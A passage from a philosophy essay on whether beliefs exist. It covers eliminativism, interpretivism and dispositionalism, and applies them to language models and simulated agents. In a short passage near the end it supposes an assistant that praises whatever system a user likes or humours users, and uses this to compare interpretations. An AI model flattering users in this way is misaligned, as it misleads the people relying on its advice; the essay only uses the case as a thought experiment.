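This argument does not show that there are no beliefs. Chairs and clothes are also too loosely defined to be useful to science, and they exist. In the 1983 chapter, Stich left open that "perhaps there are no such things as beliefs", but he later stressed that his official thesis was about what belongs in scientific psychology and did not imply that beliefs do not exist. His argument is also compatible with much of attribution-independence. Whether a town counts as "nearby" depends on whether someone is driving or walking, but calling it nearby does not change where it is. In the same way, speakers may set the standard of similarity without creating the facts about Smith that meet it.

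### When a failed theory's objects are eliminated

Even if folk psychology is badly wrong, concluding that there are no beliefs takes a further step. Stich and Ravenscroft complain that eliminativists rarely explain this step. They find it unclear whether the falsity of folk psychology is supposed to show directly that beliefs do not exist, or to show first that a mature science will not mention them.

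When scientists reject a theory, they sometimes also conclude that the things it described don't exist. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and many scientists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Scientists stopped believing in both after Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning things combine with oxygen and physicists came to understand heat as the motion of molecules. In other cases, scientists have corrected a theory without rejecting the things it described. Ptolemy was very wrong about the planets, but astronomers didn't conclude from Copernicus's work that there were no planets. Biologists also continued to believe in genes after discovering that genes are stretches of DNA.

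Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked when a new theory shows that the objects of an old one don't exist, but found no general rule in the philosophy of science. They suggested asking whether the new theory contains anything we could identify with the old objects. Moving molecules, for example, seem too different from an "exquisitely elastic" fluid for anyone to call them caloric. Since there is no measure of how different is too different, they concluded that the answer is bound to be a "judgment call". They also argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, then beliefs, like phlogiston, don't exist.

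This test requires the new theory, which nobody had in 1981. Churchland could argue that folk psychology had serious problems, but his third step, that its replacement would contain nothing like a belief, could only be a prediction.

### Lycan's objection and Stich's change of mind

Lycan thought that replacing the common-sense theory of belief with a very different one would not show that there are no beliefs. In 1988, he wrote that he was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense theory and conclude that "we were just wrong about a lot of things". In his view, the word "belief" "points dimly toward a natural kind" that psychologists will one day describe properly. On this account, people have been talking about beliefs without knowing what they are, just as they talked about water for thousands of years without knowing what it was.

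Ramsey and colleagues replied that Lycan's view is too generous. By the same reasoning, phlogiston exists and is oxygen, and the early chemists were just wrong about a lot of things. They thought the truth must lie somewhere between Lycan's view and the view that if a theory is seriously mistaken, the thing it describes doesn't exist.

A year later, Stich decided there was no such truth to find. *Do True Believers Exist?* argues that whether a failed theory was about anything depends on how words refer to things, and philosophers have two main accounts of that. On the description theory, a term refers to whatever fits all or nearly all of what the theory says about it. If folk psychology is mostly wrong about beliefs, nothing fits its description, so beliefs don't exist. But a naive version of this account makes eliminativism trivial, because nearly every theory contains some mistakes, so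 hardly anything we now believe in would exist.

On the causal-historical theory, a term refers to whatever people originally attached it to, and later speakers inherit that reference even if they are badly mistaken about it. Suppose the story of Jonah grew out of increasingly exaggerated tales about a real man who was never swallowed by a fish. Most people would say the name "Jonah" still refers to him. If "belief" works the same way, beliefs could exist even if folk psychology were almost entirely wrong.

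Stich noticed that philosophers test both accounts against intuitions about cases like Jonah's, so they are in effect describing a theory of reference that people hold implicitly. Such a theory need not cover every case. He suggested taking a theory you accept, imagining its claims replaced one after another, and asking at each step whether its central term still refers to anything. He reported that most people stop having clear intuitions once the theory is seriously wrong. Eliminativists think folk psychology is seriously wrong, so if they are right, the claim that there are no beliefs is probably neither true nor false.

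Stich added that the answer would be uninteresting even if there were one. The causal chains that link "Rebecca" to his daughter, "water" to water and "quark" to quarks have little in common except that people count them all as reference. We could easily define a slightly different relation, REFERENCE*, on which "believes that p" picks out plenty of people. If "believes" doesn't refer to anything but does REFER* to something, Stich could not see why anyone should care.

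This does not help realists much, since "there are beliefs" would then be just as indeterminate as "there are none". Hensel, in *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach*, makes a related complaint against present-day realists and sceptics, arguing that causal-historical views of reference have helped to empty the debate of content. But Stich's argument applies only if folk psychology is seriously mistaken, and he admitted that he lacked the data to show that intuitions about reference run out where he thought they did. We can also still ask whether one inner state in Smith causes both the installing and the nagging, and whether people who share his opinion are alike in other ways, without first agreeing on what "belief" refers to.

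### The charge of self-refutation

Many philosophers thought there was a quicker way to dispose of eliminativism. Lynne Rudder Baker, in 1987, was among those who argued that it undermines itself. In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. The eliminativist asserts that there are no beliefs.
2. To assert something sincerely, a person must believe it.
3. So the eliminativist has at least one belief.
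4. So it is false that there are no beliefs.

At most, this argument shows that nobody can sincerely assert eliminativism without providing a counterexample to it. It does not show that the view is contradictory. The universe contained no beliefs before there was life, and there is nothing incoherent about that.

The argument does not show even that unless its second premise is true, and that premise is part of folk psychology. Churchland explained the problem with an analogy he credited to Patricia Churchland. In it, a seventeenth-century philosopher denies that living things contain a vital spirit. A critic answers that the denial refutes itself, because if there is no vital spirit, the speaker has none and so is dead, and the words are meaningless noise. The critic has assumed that being alive requires vital spirit, which is what the speaker denies. Similarly, eliminativists hold that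 people make assertions without having beliefs.

Paul Boghossian offered a subtler version in 1990. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The arguments against the content of mental states work equally well against the content of sentences.
2. So if they succeed, no sentence has conditions under which it would be true.
3. But eliminativists say that sentences such as "Smith believes that Linux is best" are false.
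4. A sentence can be false only if it has conditions under which it would be true.

Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that Boghossian, too, had assumed something eliminativists can reject, namely that the meaning of a sentence consists in its truth conditions. They conceded that eliminativists would then need a different account of meaning, and that the difficulty of finding one makes the view implausible. But an implausible view can still be coherent. Even Lycan, in an essay against eliminativism, calls the self-refutation arguments "hopeless".

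Opponents of vitalism could eventually explain life through chemistry, but eliminativists have yet to explain what assertion, evidence and argument are if they do not involve belief. Churchland saw that such an explanation might mean changing a great deal. He imagined a future people whose language consists of strings that are neither true nor false and stand in no relation like entailment, but have other virtues. He did not describe those virtues, and until someone does, it is hard to say what eliminativists are recommending.

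### The reply from common sense

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in 1990 that folk psychology requires far less than eliminativists suppose. On their view, called common-sense functionalism, the meaning of "belief" comes from platitudes that everyone accepts, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. We find out whether there are beliefs by checking whether people fit these platitudes. Ordinary people do, so they have beliefs, and neuroscientists are unlikely to discover otherwise, because the platitudes leave open what people's brains are like.

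Lycan defends common sense differently, using a method from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore answered people who denied that material objects exist by pointing out that he had hands. He thought he could be more certain of this than of any abstract premise in an argument against it. Lycan applies the method to the claim that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa. Scientists can correct common sense, as they did about whether the sun goes round the earth. But to conclude from scientific findings that nobody has ever believed anything, an eliminativist needs a philosophical principle about when things fail to exist. Lycan thinks no such principle could be more plausible than the claim about Granny.

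This is a good point, given that philosophers have had trouble saying why phlogiston went and the planets stayed. But it supports only a modest form of realism. Lycan compares belief to solidity. Physicists discovered that a granite boulder is mostly empty space, so in one sense it is not solid, although it is still hard and resists a hammer. He allows that scientists may one day force us to distinguish a superficial sense of "believe", in which Granny clearly believes things, from a more demanding one, in which she may not. Jackson and Pettit's platitudes likewise show that Smith has a belief in the superficial sense, but leave open whether the belief is an inner cause or belongs to a natural kind. Posłajko accepts that people have beliefs but doubts these stronger claims.

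### Cognition as movement through a space

Churchland wanted to get rid of beliefs, and he also sketched what might replace them. In one of his scenarios, neuroscientists describe the state of a brain as a set of "solids" in a space with four or five dimensions, with laws for how the solids move and change. When a person sincerely says something, the brain's language areas project one of these solids onto the single dimension of a string of words. Like a shadow, the sentence carries some information about the solid but leaves out most of its structure. On this picture, folk psychologists have mistaken the sentences for the brain states they partly reflect.

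He had another reason to think sentences are a poor model of thought. He estimated that the roughly 200 million nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain can carry more than 200 million bits of information a second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. If so, most of the information moving through a person's brain moves too fast for sentences to carry.

The solids were speculation in 1981, but from about 1986 Churchland found a more definite version in artificial neural networks. By 1992 he was contrasting the two approaches in the title of a paper, *Activation vectors versus propositional attitudes*. A vector here is a list of numbers. If a layer of a network has three units, their activations at any moment are a list of three numbers, which we can treat as a point in three-dimensional space. For a layer with a thousand units, the space has a thousand dimensions.

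Suppose a network has learned to sort photographs of faces into male and female. One face produces the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) in a layer of three units, a second produces (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), and a third produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.5). If we treat each set of activations as a point, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, so the first face is about 0.14 from the second and about 1.14 from the third. After training, faces that resemble each other in ways that matter to the task tend to lie close together. Typical male faces cluster in one region, typical female faces in another, and ambiguous faces fall near the border.

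Churchland called such a space a map. Distances on it correspond to how similar faces are. On his account, concepts are regions of the map, and thinking is the transformation of one vector into another as activity passes through the network. If someone's hand covers part of a face, the network may still produce a vector close to the one for the whole face. Churchland called this ability vector completion and used it to explain how people draw conclusions from incomplete evidence. Nothing in the process resembles Fodor's mechanism, which matches one sentence with another and copies out a third.

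It is less clear whether this account eliminates beliefs. A map can be accurate or inaccurate, so a network that has one represents something and can misrepresent it. Churchland has replaced sentence-like representations with maps. If Lycan is right about the word "belief", it might have referred to such maps all along.

### Applying the account to language models

The philosopher Matthew Brown, whose dissertation Churchland supervised, thinks that people who argue about chatbots should be reading Churchland. In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, published in April 2026 on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Brown observes that Churchland originally worked out his views for artificial networks, so they apply to such networks even if the human brain works differently.

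An obvious objection is that Churchland was writing about much older technology. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, five years after the latest full statement of his view. Brown replies that the changes matter little to philosophers, even though they matter a great deal to engineers. A language model still consists of layers of units with weighted connections and still works by transforming vectors.

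Another difference is that the networks Churchland discussed mostly took in images or sounds, while language models mainly take in text. Brown argues that human writing has structure, so a network that learns from it should form maps of that structure. Since the writing also contains much of what people know about the world, the maps should contain some of that knowledge too. But the model gets it second-hand, through a medium that Churchland considered a poor representation of thought and compared in 1981 to a shadow.

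Brown uses this account against people who are sure that language models cannot reason or know anything. They often assume that reasoning means moving in an orderly way from one sentence to the next, or that knowledge requires a model of the world that chatbots lack. If Churchland is right, reasoning is the transformation of vectors, and the space of activations is the model of the world. Brown presents this as a starting point and allows that it may not hold up under closer scrutiny.

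Churchland's argument shows that such dismissals of machine knowledge rest on a disputed theory of human thought, but it doesn't show that any particular language model knows anything. Even a network with random weights turns one list of numbers into another. On Churchland's account, a network has knowledge only if distances in its space correspond to real similarities in some subject, and researchers have to check that for each model. Language models also challenge Churchland's own view. If networks can learn as much from text as they evidently do, sentences must preserve more of the structure of thought than he allowed.

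If Churchland's eliminativism is right, machines have no beliefs, but neither do people. The assistant that recommends Linux does not believe that Linux is the best operating system, and neither does Smith, so it would be a mistake to object that the assistant only produces the words while Smith believes them. On this view, neither of them intends to persuade anyone either.

Even if neither Smith nor the assistant has beliefs, the two may still differ. In 1981, Churchland compared the search for artificial intelligence with the alchemists' search for artificial gold. He expected both to succeed eventually, and noted that nuclear physicists could already make real gold in tiny amounts. But the alchemists had tried to reproduce the look and behaviour of gold without knowing what it was, and he warned that engineers might make the same mistake with intelligence. An eliminativist can therefore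 think that Smith has something the assistant lacks, but must describe it without mentioning beliefs. They might say, for instance, that Smith's map of operating systems comes partly from years of using them, and the assistant's from what people have written.

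## The view that beliefs are patterns found by interpretation

Fodor and Churchland disagreed about whether brains contain anything like sentences, but both thought the answer would help decide whether people have beliefs. Interpretivists think the answer matters much less. On their view, to believe that p is to be correctly interpretable as believing that p. For example, Smith believes that Linux is the best operating system because attributing this belief to him makes good sense of what he says and does. His brain matters because it produces behavior that fits the interpretation, and it may do so without containing a separate state for each belief.

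Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed the two classic versions of the view. Dennett started from how people predict behaviour, and Davidson from how they understand speech.

### Three ways of predicting behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett distinguishes three strategies of prediction, or stances. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance assumes that a thing will work as designed. They can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would have to return to the physical stance if someone pumped the clock full of liquid helium.

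From the intentional stance, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. The predictor expects the agent to do whatever would best achieve its goals if those beliefs were true. For example, Smith wants a fast computer, and he has used both Linux and Windows for years, so he presumably knows how each behaves. If his new laptop arrives with Windows on it, we can expect him to replace Windows with Linux.

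Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system belief in all the truths that its experience has made available and that bear on its interests. People in a room normally know who else is there, but not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, because that ratio doesn't matter to them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will itself mention true ones. For example, a man may wrongly believe there is a snake on the barstool because he seems to see one and knows he is in a bar.

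Dennett also explains why beliefs can look like sentences stored in the head. Language forces people to be more precise than their states of mind are. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. Few people want a particular number of beans, but anyone who had to name one would seem to have wanted exactly that many all along.

The intentional stance works on people nearly all the time. It also works on other mammals, on chess computers and even, in a small way, on clams, which keep their shells closed while they "believe" there is danger. Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter, so a system can be a believer even when no one is predicting its behaviour. This makes his view compatible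 with attribution-independence.

### What a perfect physicist would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that people might be as simple to some superior beings as thermostats are to engineers. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street, and so predict closing share prices days in advance, without assuming that anyone has beliefs. If attributing beliefs were only a way to make predictions, people might have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as themselves.

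Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. He or someone else could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who do not see what all these movements have in common have overlooked a real pattern.

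In a second example, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after a phone call. Mrs Gardner answers the phone, asks whether the caller is bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to buy wine on the way home. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route, and cannot understand how the human made it with so little information.

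A defender of the Martians could reply that they have not missed any event. They could calculate, one at a time, what would have followed each of the broker's alternative movements, and find the same effect on the market. They would lack only a statement of what the alternatives have in common. Whether they are then ignorant of something about the world, or just lack a convenient summary, depends on whether patterns are part of the world.

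### When a pattern is real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* defines a real pattern using an idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A series is random if the shortest way to specify it is to list every item, and it contains a pattern if a shorter description exists. On Dennett's definition, the pattern is real even if no one has thought of that description.

Take an invented grid of 100 dots, in ten rows of ten. Five of the rows look like the first row below and five like the second, in no particular order:

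●●●●●○○○○○

●●●●●●○○○○

Listing the colour of every dot takes 100 bits, one for each dot. An observer called Jones instead describes each row as "five black, five white" and lists the exceptions. Suppose her rule takes 30 bits in some agreed code. Each exception takes another seven bits, enough to pick out one dot in a hundred (2⁷ = 128). The exceptions are the five black dots in sixth place, so her description takes 30 + 5 × 7 = 65 bits. That is shorter than the list, so her pattern is real. With ten exceptions, her description in this code would take 100 bits, the same as the list.

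A second observer, Brown, describes each row as "six black, four white". Like the first observer's description, his has five exceptions, the white dots in sixth place, and takes 65 bits. If more rows of the same kind appear, both observers will predict about 95% of the dots correctly. They will bet differently on the sixth dot of every row, and each will win about half of those bets.

Dennett thinks the same thing can happen with beliefs. In his example, Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behavior well, and each treats their own failed predictions as noise. They sometimes disagree about what she will do, which might be whether she will order steak or lobster, or even whether she will kill herself. If each is right in some of these cases, and the results show no pattern that would help either predict better, Dennett holds that no deeper fact settles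 which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs.

This is a form of indeterminacy, a thesis W. V. Quine had put forward about translation. Davidson accepted it but thought it harmless. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett objects that switching between the scales never changes a prediction about the weather, whereas Jones and Brown make different predictions about Ella.

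In the dot example, though, a third observer could do better than either of the first two. The description "five black, one of either colour, four white" might take 35 bits, and specifying the sixth dots would take ten more, for a total of 45. A third interpreter of Ella would likewise say that she is torn, or that she half believes something. This interpreter agrees with Dennett that nothing settles the disputed cases, but thinks Jones and Brown were both too definite. When exact interpretations tie, that may often be a reason to prefer a vaguer one.

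Another weakness of the definition is that someone with a long enough codebook could read a game of chess into the raindrops on a window. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system has a pattern only if a short program can compute a faithful interpretation of the system as having it. This would keep Dennett's idea while leaving less to the interpreter's ingenuity.

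Dennett and Fodor disagreed about what produces the pattern. Fodor thought that the same pattern must also exist in the brain, in a cleaner form than it appears from outside. Dennett replied that many small processes could produce an orderly result without containing a copy of it. For example, a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, though nothing in the bird represents those principles.

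Dennett still holds that beliefs have effects. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people read English, and the sign's meaning would predict the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering. Dennett counts finding a predictive pattern of this sort as finding a causal power. Someone who thinks that a cause has to be a particular inner state will not accept this, so he and Fodor can both say that beliefs cause behaviour while meaning different things.

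### Davidson's radical interpreter

Davidson asked how someone who has no dictionary and no prior knowledge of a speaker's beliefs could come to understand that speaker. He called this radical interpretation. It is difficult because what people say depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and a companion admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place.) The companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. We could work out either his meaning or his belief if we knew the other, but a radical interpreter starts with neither.

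The interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker accepts, and when. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it is not, the sentence is probably true when it is raining near the speaker. That guess assumes that Kurt is usually right about the weather. Under Davidson's principle of charity, which generalizes this assumption, the interpreter should choose meanings that make the speaker mostly consistent and, as far as the interpreter can tell, mostly right. The interpreter then checks each guess against other sentences that contain the same words.

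Davidson thought that an interpreter has to be charitable. If an interpretation made nearly all of Kurt's beliefs false, we would have no reason to think that they were about rain, or that Kurt was speaking at all. Dennett agrees that most of a person's beliefs are true, even in societies that seem to have been wrong about most things. His example is the ancient philosopher Democritus. Even if every claim in Democritus's physics was false, he would still have had countless true beliefs about which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

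In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson went further and argued that only creatures with language have beliefs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken.
2. To understand this, it must grasp the difference between what is true and what someone takes to be true.
3. Only creatures that interpret one another's speech have a use for that difference, and so grasp it.
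4. So only creatures that interpret one another's speech have beliefs.

He later used surprise to illustrate the first step. Someone who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised because he realizes that his belief was false. Davidson also discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a nearby maple. It is natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. But Davidson thought that, without language, little could settle whether the dog also believes the cat is in the oldest tree in the garden, or in the tree it climbed last week.

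The dog example shows only that the dog's beliefs lack very exact content, and Dennett's customer had no exact desire about beans either. The first step of the argument is also doubtful. A dog that digs for a bone, finds nothing and tries another spot has corrected a mistake, but it is not obvious that the dog had to think it had made one. Many critics think Davidson has confused having a belief with knowing that one has it. His account of interpretation does not depend on this argument, and Dennett clearly doesn't rely on it, since he credits clams with beliefs.

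### Whether belief depends on being interpreted or on being interpretable

Neither Dennett nor Davidson thought that someone must interpret Smith before he can believe anything. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes Davidson's remark that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes. That remark is about what an interpreter could find out. But if Smith only needs to be interpretable, it is unclear what interpretation contributes to his having beliefs.

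In 2020, Posłajko pressed this point with a dilemma. *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence* (Curry 2021) traces the dilemma to the philosopher Alex Byrne. Suppose that what Smith believes depends on what an interpreter would judge. If the interpreter is an ordinary person, it is hard to explain how attributions can be false. Colleagues who see Smith with a borrowed Windows laptop might all conclude that he prefers Windows, and nothing would make them wrong. If the interpreter is ideal and knows everything relevant about Smith, she can't be wrong, but her judgements may be very unlike the ones people make. She also seems to be merely reporting facts that don't depend on her.

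Posłajko thinks that an interpretivist who escapes the dilemma by dropping the link with judgements no longer has a distinctive view. He compares beliefs with boulders, which are rocks more than 25.6 cm across. Boulders are not a natural kind, but they exist because some rocks meet the conditions for the word, and those rocks would be the same size if nobody classified them. Similarly, Smith might meet the conditions for "believes that Linux is best" even if there were no interpreters.

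Mölder replies that people have the mental states that can be canonically ascribed to them. An ascription is canonical if it combines the available information coherently and would not need revising if someone made it. This information includes the person's behaviour, background, surroundings and other ascribable mental states. The colleagues' judgement about Smith is not canonical, because they would have to withdraw it on learning who owned the laptop. Ordinary people can often reach a canonical ascription, so Mölder does not need an ideal interpreter.

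Mölder also thinks that beliefs differ from boulders. Once people have fixed what "boulder" means, they can use a tape measure to settle whether a rock is one. No such procedure exists for belief, so someone has to weigh different kinds of evidence and fit them together, with a skill that nobody can fully write down as rules. He concludes that interpretation is part of what it takes to meet the conditions for having a belief.

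This deals with the first half of the dilemma, since it explains how most people could be wrong about Smith, but it deals less well with the second. An experienced doctor may need skill that nobody can write down to recognise a disease, but the patient would have had the disease without the doctor. To show that belief is different, Mölder has to say what makes an ascription need revising. If only the facts about Smith do, the interpreter again seems to add nothing. If the standards that interpreters share also do, then belief depends on interpreters, though not on any particular judgement about Smith.

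Curry accepts a dependence of this second sort. On his view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in a pattern that fits an actual attributor's model of how someone would live if they took the world to be that way. Attributions can be false because people can apply a model wrongly. Smith's colleagues, for example, have a reasonable idea of what preferring Windows involves, but they are wrong to think he fits it. A person can also fit a model that nobody has applied to them, though Curry accepts that there could be no beliefs without interpretive models.

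On Curry's account, belief depends on people's general attitudes, as money does, while on Dennett's it is more like a recession, which can happen without such attitudes. Both accounts allow that a creature can have a belief no one has attributed to it, but they differ over creatures that lived before anyone had a model of belief. Dennett can say that these creatures had beliefs because the patterns were already there. Curry has to say either that they had none or that they had beliefs because they fit the models people have now.

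Curry's account also allows for variety in how people attribute beliefs. Dennett and Davidson tied belief to a standard of rationality. In *Interpretivism and norms* (2020), Curry cites work by philosophers and psychologists suggesting that people use many different standards when they attribute beliefs. If so, interpretivists must either stop defining belief by such standards or accept that the relevant standards change with context.

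### Whether people make beliefs into a natural kind

Curry argues in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* that beliefs can be fully real even if they depend on models that people share and so resemble conventions. He accepts Posłajko's requirement that real things belong to kinds that support generalizations and causal explanations, but holds that social practices can produce such kinds. His account relies on mindshaping, the idea that people become easier to predict because they imitate, teach and correct one another.

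Zawidzki's *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence* develops a similar proposal, that believing that p is a very specific social role. Someone who says that Linux is best and then buys a Windows laptop can expect his friends to ask why. He has to explain himself, change his mind or put up with teasing. Such pressure could keep people who share a belief behaving in roughly the same way, as social expectations do for mothers.

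Curry considers the objection that attributions might have effects even if there were no beliefs, just as accusations of witchcraft led to executions although there were no witches. He replies that the truth of a belief attribution affects what people can do with it. In his example, Alicja wants to bet on whether Jan and Lena will back Poland. If she is right about what they believe, she will predict their bets better than if she is wrong. We therefore have to mention something about Jan and Lena, not just about Alicja, to explain her success.

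In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko answers by comparing believers with heads of state. Many people really are heads of state, but some have near-dictatorial powers while others only preside at ceremonies, so knowing that someone is a head of state reveals little else about them. He thinks knowing that someone is a believer reveals just as little. In an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, a person who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe or may happily plunge in, depending on whether they like cold water.

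Wright's example does not settle the matter, because an object's mass does not determine where it will go either. Its path also depends on the forces acting on it, yet mass is as real as anything in physics. But physicists have an exact law for combining mass with force, and nobody has one for combining beliefs with desires, which is a problem for Curry and Zawidzki. Posłajko admits that he has no conclusive proof that beliefs are not a social natural kind, but he thinks the other side has so far offered only optimism that the generalizations will be found. Alicja's bets support the modest claim that true attributions help people predict one another, but a natural kind would also need to support less obvious discoveries.

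### Thermostats and lookup tables

If predictability is enough for belief, some very simple things may have beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines someone correctly predicting that his lectern will not move, on the grounds that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. He denies that this shows the lectern has beliefs, because everyone already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power.

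It is harder to deny that a thermostat has beliefs, because people can predict it by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but points out that little ties them to heat. The same device, with different attachments, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it eyes to see people shivering, enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, its inner states would have to become far more complicated, and it would fit fewer other jobs. Dennett thinks that there is no particular moment at which it would become a real believer, and that people differ from thermostats in degree, although the difference is enormous.

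In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that raises the opposite problem. Its behaviour is as rich as a person's, but it works like the chess computer that looks up every move in a table. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. An interpreter who saw only the replies would credit it with beliefs about politics, the weather and her own mood. Block concluded that it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence on display belonged to the programmers.

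Nobody could build this machine. Even if a person had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, thirty turns would allow 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sequences, far more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett calls this growth combinatorial explosion, and it is why he thinks his apparently shallow test for belief severely limits what can be inside a believer. Anything that passes the test in the real world must have some compact way of generating its behaviour. But Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle. If it would have no beliefs, then being interpretable as a believer is not the same as being one.

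The philosopher William Child distinguished two versions of interpretivism, which have different implications for such cases. According to pure interpretivism, anything that can be interpreted as having certain beliefs has them. A pure interpretivist must accept that Block's machine has beliefs, and may say that it seems to lack them only because people find such a machine so hard to imagine. Supplemented interpretivism adds some further condition that must also be met.

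Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini credit Dennett with one such condition: the intentional stance must explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This can exclude the thermostat, because "it switches the boiler on below 20 degrees" is at least as short and accurate as any description of its beliefs. Comparing the descriptions themselves also avoids making belief depend on how clever the observer is, which Dennett thought intolerable. But the condition does not exclude Block's machine, because the alternative to treating it as a believer is to consult a table larger than the universe. The intentional description therefore simplifies more in this case than in almost any other.

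An interpretivist who wants to exclude Block's machine needs a condition on how the system produces its behaviour, for example that it works out its replies instead of looking them up. Adding such a condition means giving up the idea that behaviour alone settles what someone believes. But the interpretivist still concedes much less than by accepting Fodor's theory, because a system could work out its replies without having a separate inner sentence for each belief.

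### When a machine would count as a believer

On a pure interpretivist view, a machine has beliefs if attributing them makes sense of what it does across a wide range of situations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this view to characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model controlled each character, and a program stored the character's observations as sentences, selected the important ones and had the model turn them into plans. One character began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it would be hard to say what united these conversations without mentioning this goal, and that interpretivists should therefore accept that the character had beliefs and desires.

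In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita thinks this kind of reasoning attributes too much to machines. A robot vacuum cleaner behaves as if it wants to survey a flat for dust, but he thinks that description does not match reality. He worries that words like "believe" imply that machines have the same kinds of psychological states as living things. An interpretivist can agree about the vacuum cleaner, since its design probably predicts its behavior just as well. But DeVita's wider objection assumes that "belief" refers to a state of a living mind and brain, which interpretivists deny. Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs, which require only that a system be interpretable as a believer.

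To apply the test to the assistant that recommends Linux, an interpretivist would look at what else it does. It might recommend Linux even to someone who has just praised Windows, warn a user about a program that will not run on Linux, and choose Linux when it sets up a server by itself. The claim that it believes Linux is best would then predict much of its behavior. If it instead praised whatever system the user already liked, the claim that it tells users what they want to hear would predict more. The assistant meets Davidson's language requirement more easily than a dog does, at least on the surface, but Davidson would also want to know whether it can interpret others and understand that it might be wrong.

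The two interpretations might also always predict the assistant's behaviour equally well. One interpreter could say that the assistant believes Linux is best but sometimes humours its users, and another that it has no view about operating systems but usually judges that praising Linux will please them. In that case, Dennett would say that there is no fact about which interpretation is right, while Fodor would say that there is and would look for it inside the network.

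## The view that beliefs are dispositions

Dispositionalists think that to believe that p is to be disposed to act, reason and, on some versions of the view, feel as someone who believes that p would. Anyone who knows all of Smith's dispositions concerning Linux therefore knows all there is to know about whether he believes it is best. If two interpreters agree on everything the Linux-recommending assistant would do but disagree about what it believes, a dispositionalist thinks they disagree only about words.

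A disposition is a tendency that something can have without showing it. Sugar in a dry bowl is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water, and even while Smith is asleep, he is disposed to praise Linux. Dispositionalists can therefore easily explain standing beliefs.

### Ryle and the skater

The classic statement of the view is in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), by the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. One of his examples is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater says so to himself and others, objects when anyone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other people.

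Ryle thought it was a mistake to look for an inner state of believing behind these things. He compared believing to having a profession. We only see solicitors drafting wills, defending clients and witnessing signatures. Someone who insisted that there must also be a special activity of "solicitoring" might conclude that solicitors do it behind locked doors.

According to Ryle, a statement about a disposition is an "inference-ticket". If we know that John Doe knows French, we can infer that he will understand a telegram in French. Such a statement can also explain an event without naming an earlier one. Ryle contrasted two explanations of why a glass broke, that a stone hit it and that it was brittle. A skater keeps to the edge because he believes the ice is thin, in the same sense in which the glass broke because it was brittle.

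Ryle added that people know that a wire conducts electricity without having found any hidden process in it, and that finding one would only entitle them to predictions they already make. This is true of everyday predictions, but physicists who understand why copper conducts can also predict how some untested materials will behave. Similarly, we may not need to know about inner states to attribute beliefs, but those states may still be worth knowing about.

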